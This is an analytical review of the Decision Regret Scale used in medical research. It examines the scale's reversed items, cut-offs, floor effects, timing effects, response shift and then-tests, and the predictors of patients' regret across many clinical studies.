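The smallest detectable change ranges from about 12 points in Turkey to 39 in Germany, so no single figure works for every use of the scale. A clinic that wanted to track individual patients' regret would first need to retest some of its own patients.

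### The two reversed statements

Adding up five answers makes sense if they all reflect one underlying thing, the patient's regret. Xu and colleagues tested this assumption with a single-factor statistical model, which fit the data badly. The model scored 0.60 on one common index of fit, where researchers look for at least 0.95, and 0.42 on another, where they look for 0.06 or less.

The researchers traced the problem to the two reversed statements, one about regret and one about harm. Patients' answers to them were more alike than a shared level of regret could explain. Once the researchers allowed for this extra link, the two indices improved to 0.995 and 0.05. Haun and colleagues had to make the same adjustment in Germany, although their original model was much closer to fitting.

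Xu and colleagues suggest two explanations. The reversed wording may have affected how people answered, or the statements may measure different kinds of regret, one about the option and the other about the outcome. The first explanation seems more likely, because the second fits poorly with the Dutch prostate trial, in which only the statement about harm stood apart from the rest.

The effect on apparent rates of regret is large. The table gives the share of patients who answered each statement unfavourably to their choice, either by disagreeing with a favourable statement or by agreeing with an unfavourable one. The second column comes from the item results in *Decision regret after prostate biopsy for prostate cancer diagnosis*, the Korean study that counted regret from a single statement.

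| Answer counted as regret | Chinese inpatients | Korean biopsy patients |
|---|---|---|
| The decision was not right | 0.9% | 4.9% |
| I regret the choice | 18.5% | 5.3% |
| I would not choose the same again | 1.4% | 11.2% |
| The choice did me a lot of harm | 15.8% | 7.2% |
| The decision was not wise | 1.9% | 5.4% |
| Total score above 25 | 39.8% | – |

A researcher could truthfully report that 1%, 18% or 40% of the Chinese patients regretted their decisions, depending on the measure. The total score gives the highest figure, 40%, because mild and neutral answers add up.

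The Chinese answers also show that at least 12% of patients agreed both that they regretted the choice and that it was right, since 18.5% agreed with the first statement and only 6.5% failed to agree with the second. Some may have meant both, because a patient can be sorry that she had to choose an operation and still think she made the right choice. But many probably agreed out of habit or didn't notice that the statements were worded in opposite directions.

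This matters because the published figures imply that the two statements account for about 56% of the variation in total scores. They have this much influence because patients' answers to them varied much more than their answers to the other three. The statement about regret was also the least repeatable of the five, which is a problem for researchers who rely on it alone. Its agreement between the two interviews, corrected for chance, was 0.66, compared with 0.81 for the statements about having made the right decision and making the same choice again.

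In the Korean study, the unfavourable answers are spread more evenly across the questions, and the question about making the same choice again has the highest rate. About half of those men described the pain after their biopsy as very severe. A man might well refuse another biopsy and still be glad to know whether he has cancer.

The DRS can have very low internal consistency. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Decision‐Making Readiness and Its Influencing Factors Among Lung Cancer Patients Receiving Chemotherapy*, gave it to 452 hospital patients in Beijing and found an alpha of only 0.40. They also multiplied by 5 instead of 25 when scoring it, so the maximum was 20. Their median of 9 equals 45 on the usual scale, so it looks misleadingly low beside scores from other studies.

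Someone who ticks "agree" throughout would also get that score. Habitual agreement could therefore explain both results, because agreeing with both favourable and unfavourable statements produces conflicting answers, which lowers alpha. The same patients answered three other questionnaires much more consistently, with alphas from 0.84 to 0.94. That doesn't rule out habitual agreement, which raises alpha if a questionnaire's statements are all favourable or all unfavourable.

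Patients may also have answered inconsistently because chemotherapy involves a series of decisions and they had different ones in mind. Wang and colleagues advise caution about all their results on regret. They found almost no correlation (0.005) between regret and patients' readiness to take part in decisions, but such inconsistent answers could easily have hidden a real relationship.

### Where the cut-offs come from

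Xu and colleagues wanted to find which DRS score indicates serious regret. Ideally they would have compared the scores with independent evidence of who seriously regrets their decision, but nobody has such evidence, so they used depression instead. They gave patients a two-question depression screen and found that a DRS score of 25 best separated those who screened positive from the rest.

Regret scores separated depressed patients from those who weren't depressed only weakly. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen depressed patient has a higher regret score than a randomly chosen patient who isn't depressed, counting ties as half. It was 0.64, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

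The published figures are also inconsistent. They imply that 69% of the patients classed as having high regret and 62% of those classed as having low regret were depressed. The rate for the whole sample would then have to fall between those two figures, but the paper's description of the patients gives it as 46%.

Even a flawless analysis of this kind would find a cut-off for depression rather than regret. A patient may be depressed because she is seriously ill but have no doubts about her treatment, while another may be sure that she chose badly without being depressed. If researchers use this cut-off and then find that regretful patients are more often depressed, the result also partly reflects how the cut-off was chosen.

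Xu and colleagues note that their result matches a boundary other researchers already used, but they advise caution because so little clinical evidence supports it. Haun and colleagues used the same method with complicated grief as the target and arrived at a cut-off of 43, with an area under the curve of 0.62. They described the scale as rather poor at identifying people with significant regret, and recommended it only for research and for screening followed by a proper assessment.

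Researchers still use 25 as a cut-off, but they label the scores above it differently. Becerra-Perez and colleagues called scores above 25, meaning 30 or more, moderate to strong regret. *Decision regret of cancer patients after radiotherapy* (Rühle, Wieland and colleagues, 2024) called the same range strong, and *Relationship between decision regret, anxiety, and depression in surrogate decision-makers* called it high. *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret*, a Canadian survey, acknowledges that no standardised cut-off exists, but that researchers commonly count any score above 0 as regret and any score above 25 as an important level of regret. A widow with a score of 40 would have strong regret by the radiotherapy study's standard but fall below Haun and colleagues' threshold for significant regret.

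### Scores near zero

The 43% of Becerra-Perez and colleagues' Canadian patients who scored zero show a floor effect, meaning that the scale cannot distinguish among them or record any improvement in them. Rühle and colleagues found similar scores among 207 German radiotherapy patients. Again 43% scored zero and the median was 5, although these patients answered a median of 23 months after treatment and the Canadians answered after only two weeks.

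The share of people who score zero varies widely between groups. It ranged from 14% to 98% of patients in 14 earlier studies that Becerra-Perez and colleagues cite. Haun and colleagues found no floor effect (clustering at the lowest score) among bereaved relatives and friends.

The pile-up makes averages hard to interpret. The Canadian scores had a mean of 11.7 and a larger standard deviation, 15.1, which is typical when most people score near zero and a minority score much higher. If the mean rises by three points, everyone may have become slightly less enthusiastic, or a few people may have become very unhappy.

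Many common statistical methods also assume a more even spread than regret scores have. Becerra-Perez and colleagues tried to correct this with a log transformation. When that failed, they analysed the three categories of regret instead, which made their results depend on unsettled cut-offs.

Floor effects also limit how much improvement a patient's score can show. By the Chinese estimate, a score has to fall by about 25 points before the change can be distinguished from measurement error, so only patients who start at about 25 or higher can show a detectable improvement. Most of the Canadian patients started below that. Eliminating regret entirely would have lowered the Canadian average by only 11.7 points.

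The standard error is also misleading for these patients because it is an average across the whole group. A patient who strongly endorsed her choice on every statement already has the lowest possible score, so error can only raise her score next time.

### The smallest change that matters

The minimal important difference is the smallest change in score that patients care about. Researchers have to estimate it separately from the smallest detectable change, often by comparing changes in score with an outside indicator, such as patients' own reports of whether they feel better or worse.

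Haun and colleagues wanted to set a minimal important difference for their version of the DRS but could not, because they had no suitable indicator of regret to compare it with. Becerra-Perez and colleagues also concluded that the clinical significance of different scores was still unknown. In a large enough study, researchers can show that a four-point fall in the average is unlikely to be due to chance, but they have no established way to tell whether four points would matter to a patient.

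## How answers change with the time of asking

Becerra-Perez and colleagues asked their Canadian patients about regret two weeks after a consultation. The German researchers asked men about regret more than 16 years after prostate surgery, on average. Comparing such surveys cannot show how regret develops, because each one involved different people. *Association of Patient Comorbidities With Treatment Regret* cites one study in which 13% of men regretted their prostate cancer treatment after 5 years, and another in which 14.6% did after 15 years. These similar figures do not show that regret barely changes over a decade, because nobody knows how the men in the second study would have answered at 5 years.

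A single survey of people at different times after treatment has the same weakness. Rühle and colleagues surveyed German radiotherapy patients, whose average regret score was 14.9 in the first six months after treatment, 8.1 towards the end of the second year, 18.8 in the third year and 8.0 after more than five years. These differences are probably due to chance, since some of the groups had fewer than 20 patients and the overall correlation between time and regret was only −0.08. Even a clear trend would have been hard to interpret, because patients who still attend a clinic after five years may differ from those who have stopped coming.

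### Asking the same people again

Hurwitz, Cullen and colleagues (2017) avoided this problem in *Longitudinal regret after treatment for low- and intermediate-risk prostate cancer* by giving the DRS to the same men 6, 12, 24 and 36 months after treatment. The 652 men attended an American military hospital. Of these, 395 had surgery, 141 had external radiotherapy, 41 had brachytherapy (radioactive sources placed inside the prostate) and 75 chose surveillance. Regret was low after every treatment, and the differences between the groups could have been due to chance.

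Although those scores were low, regret seems to have risen over time after radiotherapy and fallen under surveillance, as Rühle and colleagues report in discussing the study. This is weak evidence because so few men were under surveillance, but it fits what is known about when each treatment causes harm.

Surgery does much of its damage at once, while some of the damage from radiotherapy appears later. The Sperling Prostate Center, a clinic, quotes the summary of a study of 166,581 men treated between 2000 and 2017. Surgery carried a higher short-term risk of urinary complications that needed a medical procedure, and radiotherapy carried a greater risk as time went on. A survey at six months would therefore tend to make radiotherapy look better than a survey at five years.

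Surveillance follows a different timetable. A man who chooses it has no surgical wound or radiation damage, but he knows from the first day that his cancer is untreated. Each reassuring test may make him more comfortable with his choice. The main medical risk of waiting, that the cancer will spread, takes much longer to appear. Hurwitz and colleagues stopped asking after three years, when few men would have learned that their cancer had spread.

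Even a cancer that is starting to return may not affect regret for some time. In the same study, men whose blood tests suggested a recurrence after surgery had about as much regret as the other surgical patients. A rising blood marker causes no symptoms, so a man can have one for years and feel well.

Harvard Health's *Study investigates treatment regret among prostate cancer survivors* raises the possibility that regret grows as men stop worrying about survival and start to notice the side effects more. This is plausible, but the research it describes can't confirm it, because the researchers surveyed 934 men 1, 2, 5 and 15 years after treatment but asked about regret only in the last survey.

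Breast cancer patients gave steadier answers. In *Decision Regret following Treatment for Localized Breast Cancer*, Martinez, Li and colleagues (2015) surveyed 1,536 women from the Detroit and Los Angeles areas nine months after diagnosis and again about four years later. Average regret rose from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 20, equivalent to a rise from 24.5 to 27 out of 100.

Regret rose much more than that average among women whose cancer had come back. Martinez, Resnicow and Hawley (2013) had reported on 1,497 of these women in a conference abstract with the same title. Converted to a 100-point scale, regret rose by 13.5 points among the 86 women who had a recurrence and by 2.6 points among the rest. Because only 6% of the women had a recurrence, their larger rise barely affected the overall average.

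The type of surgery made a difference only among women with a recurrence. Those who had one breast removed became less regretful over time relative to those who had kept the breast, by about 34 points out of 100. This may be because a woman whose cancer returns after the smaller operation can easily imagine that the larger one would have prevented it. The estimate is shaky because it probably rests on few women. If women with a recurrence had chosen their operations in the same proportions as everyone else, only about 22 would have had a single mastectomy.

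Over shorter periods, average scores have usually changed very little. *Investigating Psychological Impact after Receiving Genetic Risk Results* followed people who had genetic screening and found that several emotions, pleasant and unpleasant, faded between six weeks and six months, while regret stayed about the same. In *Ninety Days of Preoperative Endocrine Therapy Informs Patient and Physician Preference*, women with breast cancer tried a hormone drug before surgery to help them decide about radiotherapy, and 48 of them later completed the DRS.

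*Decisional Regret in Female Oncofertility Decision Making* describes three trials in which women with cancer answered the DRS twice after deciding whether to try to preserve their fertility. Some received a decision aid. In the trial with the lowest scores, regret fell slightly among those women and rose slightly among the others, a difference that could have been due to chance. The table compares its results with those of the other studies, with every score out of 100.

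| Decision | First average | Second average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic screening | 12.4 (6 weeks) | 11.0 (6 months) | −1.4 |
| Breast cancer, after trying a hormone drug | 7.8 (6 months) | 5.6 (1 year) | −2.2 |
| Breast cancer, Detroit and Los Angeles | 24.5 (9 months) | 27.0 (about 4 years later) | +2.5 |
| Fertility, with a decision aid | 14.2 (4–6 weeks) | 12.9 (6–12 months) | −1.3 |
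| Fertility, without the aid | 13.9 (4–6 weeks) | 17.6 (6–12 months) | +3.7 |

These averages all moved by less than four points, but the other fertility trials show that much larger changes are possible. At the first survey, no group in the three trials averaged more than 24.4. By the later survey, the highest averages were 45.8 with a decision aid and 49.1 without one. Even 12 months is early for this decision, because a woman may not learn what she lost by it until she tries to have a child, which could be many years after her cancer treatment.

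Studies also measure time from different events. Hurwitz and colleagues counted from treatment, and Martinez and colleagues from diagnosis. Hilger, Schostak and colleagues (2021), in *Time pressure predicts decisional regret in men with localized prostate cancer*, surveyed men before treatment and then 6, 12 and 18 months after the first survey. A man who had surgery five months after the first survey would answer the six-month questionnaire only a month after his operation, when he might still be recovering. In Hurwitz and colleagues' study, he would have had six months to recover.

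Any single date will therefore suit some treatments better than others. Asking several times is the obvious solution, but each round may distress some patients. When Rühle and colleagues asked 200 people about the DRS, 15% said answering it had distressed them considerably.

### Regretting it now and having ever regretted it

Researchers can also calculate two very different rates of regret from repeated surveys. For example, a woman may be content with her sterilisation for years and then want a child.

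If researchers interview 100 sterilised women four times over 14 years and five express regret each time, the rate at each interview is 5%. The cumulative rate, the share of women who have ever expressed regret, could be as low as 5% if the same five women do so every time, or as high as 20% if five different women do each time. Both rates are correct, but a woman considering the operation could easily mistake the cumulative rate for her chance of regretting it 14 years later.

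A cumulative rate can never fall, because a woman who regrets her sterilisation in the second year and is content by the tenth still counts as having regretted it. This also makes the rate sensitive to careless answers. Suppose a woman has no regret but has a 3% chance of giving a regretful answer by mistake at each interview. Over four interviews, her chance of doing so at least once is 1 − 0.97⁴, or about 11%. Interviewing her more often would raise the rate, even though her feelings had not changed.

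Long studies also lose participants. Researchers can partly allow for this by calculating the rate in stages:

cumulative rate = 1 − (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

Here n is the number of women at each interview who have not expressed regret before, and d is the number who express it for the first time. Suppose 20 of 1,000 women express regret at the first interview, 24 of the remaining 800 at the second, and 20 of the remaining 400 at the third. The cumulative rate is 1 − 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95, or 9.7%. Dividing the 64 regretful women by the original 1,000 gives 6.4%, but this assumes that none of the women who dropped out later came to regret their decision. The cumulative rate assumes instead that women who leave the study are as likely to develop regret as those who stay. That would be wrong if, for example, regretful women were more likely to avoid the interviewer.

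Researchers comparing regret among women sterilised at 25 and at 40 need to follow both groups for the same length of time. Otherwise, the group followed for longer has more chances to report regret.

Researchers can also count how many women ask about a reversal or have one. Asking takes more effort than answering a question about regret, so some women who regret being sterilised will never ask. A woman with a new partner might want a reversal and still think sterilisation was the right choice at the time. Having a reversal also depends on money, health and finding a willing surgeon. The number of reversals is therefore a poor estimate of how many women regret being sterilised.

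### When the patient's standards change

A patient's answer can also change because she now understands the question differently. This is one form of response shift, a change in a person's standards, priorities or understanding of a concept that alters their answers to an unchanged question. *Response shifting* (Schick-Makaroff, Davey and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies that investigated it using interviews and similar methods.

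Recalibration is a change in a person's internal standard. In one of the studies, just over half of the stem cell transplant survivors interviewed described a change in what they counted as a good quality of life, and some called theirs good for their age or good considering what they had been through. They might have rated the same life lower before they were ill.

More than half of the same transplant survivors described reprioritisation, a change in how much different things mattered to them. Work, money, their appearance and a tidy home had become less important, and family and friends had become more important.

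In reconceptualisation, the concept changes meaning. People on dialysis at first described a good life as thriving, but as their health declined they came to see it more as surviving. This form is hard to identify. Many of the transplant survivors struggled to say whether their idea of quality of life had changed, and the researchers had difficulty separating reconceptualisation from reprioritisation.

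These studies were about health and quality of life, but the same changes could affect answers to the DRS. A man left incontinent by prostate surgery might at first agree that his choice did him a lot of harm. Three years later, having met men with worse problems, he might disagree, even though he is just as incontinent. He might also become more certain that surgery was right because sex now matters less to him and seeing his grandchildren matters more.

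Experience can make patients' judgments harsher, too. In another study in the review, men with prostate cancer initially rated their quality of life too favourably because their side effects had only just begun and they did not yet know what living with them would be like. Asking them only at that stage would have missed the harsher judgment that came with experience.

Some apparent response shifts may have simpler explanations. Researchers in another study found that men treated for prostate cancer tended to leave out urinary, bowel and especially sexual problems when they rated their health. The men described these problems readily when asked, but didn't consider them relevant to "health". A man can therefore rate his health as good and still have serious side effects that might make him regret his treatment.

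Researchers disagree about whether all three changes distort the results. Jakola, Solheim and colleagues (2016), in *Is there a response shift in generic health-related quality of life*, note that some researchers count only recalibration as response shift. On that view, a patient who finds new priorities is coping, and her quality of life really has improved.

If a man cares less about sex at 70 than he did at 60, and says he doesn't regret a choice he made at 60, his answer is an honest report of how he feels. But it is poor evidence that he chose well, because he is now judging the choice by values he didn't hold when he made it.

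### The then-test

The then-test is the most common way to look for recalibration. It has three steps:

1. Before treatment, the patient rates her health. This is the baseline.
2. At follow-up, she rates her health as it is now.
3. Immediately afterwards, she rates her health before treatment again, as she sees it now.

In the last step, she should make a new judgment and not try to reproduce her original answer. The idea is that she gives the second and third ratings so close together that she will use the same standard for both. If her standard has changed since the baseline, her new rating of that earlier time should differ from the original. Researchers then calculate:

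conventional change = follow-up − original baseline

perceived change = follow-up − re-rated baseline

response shift = perceived change − conventional change

The follow-up rating cancels out of the last line, so the supposed response shift is simply the original baseline minus the re-rated one.

*Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* (McPhail and Haines, 2010) illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary patient, Bill, who sees his doctor six months after a prostate operation. He rates his health on a scale from 0 (the worst he can imagine) to 10 (the best).

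| What Bill is rating | Rating |
|---|---|
| His health six months ago, as he rated it then | 3 |
| His health now | 5 |
| His health six months ago, as he sees it now | 9 |
| What he thinks he answered six months ago | 6 |

Bill has improved by two points by the conventional calculation, from 3 to 5, but he now rates his earlier state at 9, which would mean he has got worse by four. Under the then-test, the six-point difference between his two ratings of that earlier state counts as a response shift. Bill gives this interpretation some support when he tells the doctor that he hadn't known how bad his symptoms could get.

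But Bill also misremembers his original answer as 6, when it was 3. After the doctor reads out the old notes, he remembers how anxious he had been. McPhail and Haines correct his perceived change for the three-point memory error, which moves it from −4 to −1. Depending on the method, Bill has improved by two points, got worse by four or got worse by one, and his record cannot show which is right.

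The then-test would need a different baseline for regret, because nobody can regret a treatment before choosing it. Researchers could use the first regret survey. A man who scored only 10 at six months might say at three years that he had regretted his operation a great deal back then. He may have hidden his regret in the first survey, or his present feelings may have changed how he remembers that time.

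### How large the shifts are

*Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes* (Marmura, Getgood and Bryant, 2026) reports a then-test in 171 Canadian patients, with an average age of 24, who had surgery to reconstruct a knee ligament. They rated their knees before surgery and again one and two years later, when they also re-rated how their knees had been before the operation. Their ratings produced six scores, each from 0 (worst) to 100 (best).

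The patients generally remembered their knees as worse than they had reported at the time. The average score for symptoms such as swelling and stiffness was 64 before surgery and 79 a year later, an improvement of 15 points. Looking back, the patients put their earlier symptoms at 49, which doubles the improvement to 30 points. Across the six scores, the average difference between the remembered and original ratings ranged from 3 to 18 points. The smallest difference, for sport after one year, could have been due to chance.

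Marmura and colleagues called a shift of more than 10 points meaningful. By this standard, between 52% and 77% of patients had a meaningful shift, depending on the score and the year. Random variation could account for many of these shifts. When planning the study, the researchers assumed that a patient's score would vary at random by about 10 points. If that is right, two ratings of the same knee would differ by more than 10 points in about 48% of patients.

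Random error, though, would produce as many upward shifts as downward ones. After a year, 62% of patients recalled their symptoms as more than 10 points worse than they had originally reported, while only 13% recalled them as more than 10 points better. Recall was therefore systematically biased, even if the study exaggerates how many patients the bias affected.

Jakola and colleagues asked 73 Norwegian brain tumour patients to rate their health before surgery and six months later, and then to re-rate their pre-surgery health. The average original rating and re-rating were nearly the same, at 0.78 and 0.77 on an index where 1 is perfect health. But the 16 patients whose health had clearly worsened re-rated their earlier health 0.13 lower than they had first reported, while the 14 whose health had clearly improved re-rated theirs 0.10 higher.

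Jakola and colleagues concluded that patients adjust their standards to their circumstances, which makes both decline and improvement look smaller. Chance could produce the same pattern. Suppose a patient gives an unusually favourable answer before surgery. If her answers at follow-up are more typical, both for her current health and for her health before surgery, she will seem to have declined and to have lowered her opinion of her earlier health. Because the researchers used the original rating both to sort the patients and to measure the shift, an error in that rating affects both results. Both shifts were also smaller than 0.15, the threshold the team had chosen beforehand for clinical importance.

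In one study, the knee patients who improved thought they had been worse before surgery than they had said at the time, while in the other, the brain tumour patients who improved thought they had been better than they had said. Researchers therefore cannot apply a correction from one group of patients to another.

### Changed standards or faulty memory

The main objection to the then-test is that it cannot distinguish a patient who has changed her standards from one who misremembers how she was. McPhail and Haines tried to separate these two explanations in 101 older patients who typically stayed 38 days at a hospital in Brisbane. At discharge, the patients took the usual then-test and also tried to recall the answers they had given on admission.

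On a scale from 0 to 100, the patients rated their health at an average of 63 on admission and 73 at discharge. Looking back, they re-rated their health on admission as 46, so they perceived an improvement almost three times as large as the conventional measure, which compares the two original ratings. They also misremembered their original admission ratings as averaging about 48. Correcting for this error reduced the perceived improvement from 27 points to 11, close to the conventional figure of 9. On a second measure of health, the correction reduced the share of patients with a sizeable gap between perceived and conventional change from 83% to 8%.

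McPhail and Haines attributed most of the disagreement to faulty recall, but their correction has a weakness. After the correction, perceived change differs from conventional change only by the gap between how the patient now rates her earlier health and how she remembers rating it at the time. The patients gave these two answers one after the other, about the same few days, and many may have given nearly the same answer twice because the questions seemed identical. A patient whose standards had changed might also assume that she had always held the new ones, so the response shift itself could make her misremember her original answer.

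A study of patients' reasoning raises more doubts about the then-test. In *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015) asked 24 cancer patients in Amsterdam to think aloud while answering seven questions about their health. The patients did this around the start of radiotherapy and again on their last day of treatment, when they also did the then-test.

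The then-test depends on patients using the same standard when they rate their present and past health on the same day, but they often didn't. The researchers compared several parts of the patients' reasoning, including how they interpreted the question and whom or what they compared themselves with. These differed in 57% of comparisons between the two same-day ratings and in 54% of comparisons between ratings of current health made weeks apart, so the then-test had not made their reasoning more consistent.

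One woman rated her current quality of life as 3 out of 7 because she was comparing it with her life before cancer. Minutes later, on the then-test, she rated her life just before radiotherapy as 7 because she was comparing it with how she felt now. She used a different comparison each time, so the difference between the ratings does not measure change against a single standard, although the researchers concede that she may have been following the then-test's instructions.

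The patients' accounts of the past were also inconsistent. In 102 of 162 answers, they referred to a different period than they had originally, described their health differently, or both. Not all of these inconsistencies were failures of memory, because patients had often ignored the instruction to consider only the past week when they first answered. Someone who followed it the second time would count as inconsistent.

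Some patients seemed to infer how they had been before from how they felt now. This could explain the knee patients' results without any change in standards. A young man who has had a major operation and spent a year on rehabilitation may reason that his knee must have been terrible beforehand.

Marmura and colleagues reply that most of the concern about memory comes from studies of older people, often with conditions that could affect their thinking. They also chose the 10-point threshold to exclude small errors of recall. Neither reply is very convincing, because people with good memories can also reconstruct the past from the present, and the Brisbane patients' average error in recalling their own answers was about 16 points.

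Their best evidence comes from interviews with patients who had had the same operation. The researchers showed them their original scores and asked them to explain the differences. Patients described how injury, surgery and recovery had changed the way they thought about sport and quality of life. They generally did not say that they had forgotten, or accept the old scores as the truth. This supports the idea that their standards had changed, but people can also invent a sensible explanation for a mistake once somebody points it out. Marmura and colleagues accept that their figures probably mix changed perspectives with faulty recall, and that no valid method exists for separating the two.

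Other interviews suggest that both happen. In one study that Schick-Makaroff and colleagues reviewed, 14 of 65 cancer patients gave explanations that pointed to a response shift. The other 51 did not, mostly because their health had stayed the same. In another study, people with lung cancer described changing their standards for fatigue but also had trouble remembering how tired they had been. Ten of the 14 research teams acknowledged other possible explanations, such as faulty recall or patients' difficulty describing their experiences. All 14 teams had set out to study response shift, which may have inclined them to find it.

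To get around the problem, Marmura and colleagues recommend comparing treatment groups at the same follow-up date and adjusting for baseline scores, instead of measuring how much each patient has changed. This works well if both treatments affect patients' standards equally, but they may not. McPhail and Haines describe a hypothetical trial in which patients have such a painful recovery from surgery that they rate their later pain as mild by comparison. The surgery then appears to have relieved their pain when it hasn't. Prostate surgery and surveillance are also very different experiences, so equal DRS scores three years later may not mean that the two groups of men regret their choices equally.

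## What regret scores reflect besides the quality of the choice

Becerra-Perez and colleagues, who surveyed the Canadian family-practice patients, also reviewed 59 studies that had used the DRS for real health decisions. The average scores reported in 44 of these studies had a mean of 16.5 out of 100. Regret was usually low but much higher after some decisions. The factors that most often predicted regret were decisional conflict, dissatisfaction with the decision, poor physical health afterwards, and anxiety. Szproch and Maguire (2022), in *A systematic review of the factors associated with regret post-cancer treatment*, found similar factors in 72 studies of cancer patients, along with the type of treatment and a lack of social support.

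A patient's regret score can rise because the treatment went badly, because she decided under pressure, because she is anxious on the day she fills in the form, or because she imagines that the other option would have gone better. Most of these factors have little to do with whether she chose well, and the total score doesn't show which of them raised it. To tell them apart, researchers need comparisons in which one factor varies while some of the others stay the same.

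### How the treatment turned out

Wallis, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Treatment Modality, Functional Outcomes, and Baseline Characteristics With Treatment-Related Regret*, followed 2,072 American men with localised prostate cancer. Five years after diagnosis, 16% of those who had surgery regretted their treatment, compared with 11% after radiotherapy and 7% under surveillance.

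The researchers compared the groups' odds of regret, meaning the share of men who had regret divided by the share who didn't. An odds ratio of 2 means that one group's odds are twice the other's. After adjusting for differences between the men at the start, the researchers found an odds ratio of 2.40 for surgery compared with surveillance. When they also adjusted for the men's later symptoms, the ratio fell to 1.73, and the remaining difference between the groups could be due to chance. So a good part of the extra regret after surgery probably came from its side effects. Loss of sexual function was the only change in function clearly linked to regret.

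Wallis, Klaassen and Barocas (2022) explain in *Making the "Right Choice"* that expectations were an even stronger predictor of regret. Among men who said their treatment had worked a lot worse than they expected, 71% had regret, compared with 13% of the others. For side effects that were a lot worse than expected, the figures were 48% and 10%. Both odds ratios stayed above 5 after adjustment for the men's symptoms. This suggests that two men with equally poor function can feel very differently about their choice if only one had been warned.

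However, these men were judging their old expectations in hindsight. Someone who regrets an operation may come to believe that his surgeon promised more than the surgeon did.

*Association of Patient Belief About Success of Antibiotics for Appendicitis and Outcomes* (Zhang, Voldal and colleagues, 2022) uses data from CODA, an American trial that randomly assigned adults with appendicitis to antibiotics or surgery. Before learning their assignment, patients rated how successful they thought antibiotics could be. The table shows outcomes for 425 of the patients who then received antibiotics.

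| Belief in antibiotics beforehand | Had surgery within 30 days | High regret or dissatisfaction at 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuccessful or unsure | 28% | 19% |
| Intermediate | 19% | 18% |
| Completely successful | 14% | 13% |

The differences in the last column could be due to chance, but the most confident patients had the least regret, and we would expect the opposite if high hopes led to regret. Fewer of them needed an operation, so their hopes also came true more often. Disappointment may still cause regret, but these results are not evidence that optimism does.

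Researchers have had more trouble showing that regret depends on whether the cancer returns. In *Function drives 1‐year decision regret in radical prostatectomy*, Hirtsiefer, Kümmel and colleagues (2026) surveyed 419 German and Austrian men a year after prostate surgery. Urinary and sexual problems predicted regret, but a rise in the blood marker that signals recurrence did not. Only 26 men had such a rise, and the 95% confidence interval for its odds ratio ran from 0.4 to 4.9, so a recurrence could have more than halved the odds of regret or nearly quintupled them. The team also counted any score of 10 or more as high regret, while Becerra-Perez and colleagues would call a score of 10 mild.

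Tews, Hinz and colleagues (2025), in *Decision regret in patients with head-and-neck cancer undergoing radiotherapy*, found more regret after a recurrence, with an average score of 31.1 compared with 21.8 without one. After the researchers adjusted for quality of life, fear of the cancer progressing and other factors, the gap shrank to 6 points and could have been due to chance. The adjustment may have removed part of the real effect, because a recurrence makes people feel worse and more afraid.

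A study of children with appendicitis comes closer to isolating the effect of the outcome. *Demographic and Clinical Characteristics Associated With the Failure of Nonoperative Management* used data from a nonrandomized trial of 1,068 patients and reported on families who had chosen to avoid surgery. A year later, those whose treatment had succeeded were more satisfied with their decision than those whose treatment had failed. Both groups had made the same choice, and much of the difference between them was luck. Their odds were not identical, though, because children in more pain at the start were more likely to need surgery during their hospital stay.

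Worse outcomes don't always lead to more regret. *Decision regret following surgical management of pilonidal disease* covers several operations for an infected cavity near the tailbone. Patients whose surgeons left the wound open to heal had the lowest rate of healing (59%) and were the most likely to be dissatisfied with their procedure. Yet average regret six months after surgery was similar for all the operations, at about 14.5. The patients with open wounds had given their doctors the highest ratings for involving them in the decision, which may have protected them from regret.

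### How the decision was made

Becerra-Perez and colleagues could test that idea with recordings of the Canadian consultations. Trained coders listened for 12 things a doctor can do to involve a patient in a decision, and scored each consultation from 0 to 100. After each visit, the patient completed the Decisional Conflict Scale.

Patients with significant decisional conflict had 3.42 times the odds of being in a higher category of regret than patients without it, after adjustment for age, education and characteristics of the doctor. Moderate to strong regret affected 22% of patients with conflict and about 8% of those without it. The scores coders gave doctors, based on what they heard, made no detectable difference to regret. Patients whose doctors scored 25 or less had almost the same odds of regret as the rest (odds ratio 1.03).

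The average consultation scored only 25, and half scored between 19 and 29, so the researchers had very few examples of thorough involvement to compare with the others. The 95% confidence interval, from 0.60 to 1.75, is also consistent with a useful benefit or a real harm. For both reasons, the study doesn't show that involving patients is useless.

The result for decisional conflict also needs caution, because each patient filled in both questionnaires, some statements appear in similar form on both, and a patient who tends to doubt herself will score badly on both. A hard choice between two poor options could also cause both conflict and regret, however well the doctor handled it.

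Patients' own accounts of their consultations give mixed results:

- In *Decision regret after external beam radiotherapy and high dose-rate brachytherapy boost*, men who reported less shared decision-making had more regret (a correlation of −0.29). They were answering at least two years after treatment, when their regret may have coloured their memories.
- Among the men in Hirtsiefer and colleagues' study, 63% of those with low regret and 61% of those with high regret said they had shared the decision with their doctor.
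- Wallis and colleagues cite a study in which 12.1% of men who had discussed every treatment option had regret, compared with 18.1% of those who had not.

In *Regret on Choice of Colorectal Cancer Screening Modality* (2015), Wong, Ching and colleagues asked their questions before anyone knew the outcome, as the Dutch prostate researchers did. They surveyed 4,341 people at a bowel cancer screening centre in Hong Kong. After a talk about the options, participants had 30 minutes to choose between a stool test every year and a single colonoscopy, and they could not switch later. Right after choosing, they rated four statements very similar to those in the DRS.

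People who had felt more pressure while choosing had between 2.3 and 2.6 times the odds of regret. People who were unsure whether anyone over 50 needed screening also had more regret. Wong and colleagues infer that regret this early must come from the process of deciding. The finding about pressure is weaker than the study's size suggests, because the published figures include pressure ratings from only about half of the participants, and those participants rated pressure and regret at the same visit.

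The researchers then recorded who kept to the programme over the next four years. About 24% did not, and people who had expressed regret were more likely to be among them. This is a rare case of a regret score predicting later behaviour, which makes it harder to dismiss such scores as reflecting only a passing mood.

The paper's abstract and main table give different figures for the strength of the link. The abstract reports an odds ratio of 2.19 and that 2.8% of participants regretted their choice. The main table gives an odds ratio of 1.53 for a cut-off of 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. That cut-off is very low, since a person who mildly endorses her choice on every statement scores exactly 2, and the average score was 1.79. The 2.8% therefore probably refers to the stricter cut-off of 3, for which the table gives an odds ratio of 2.27.

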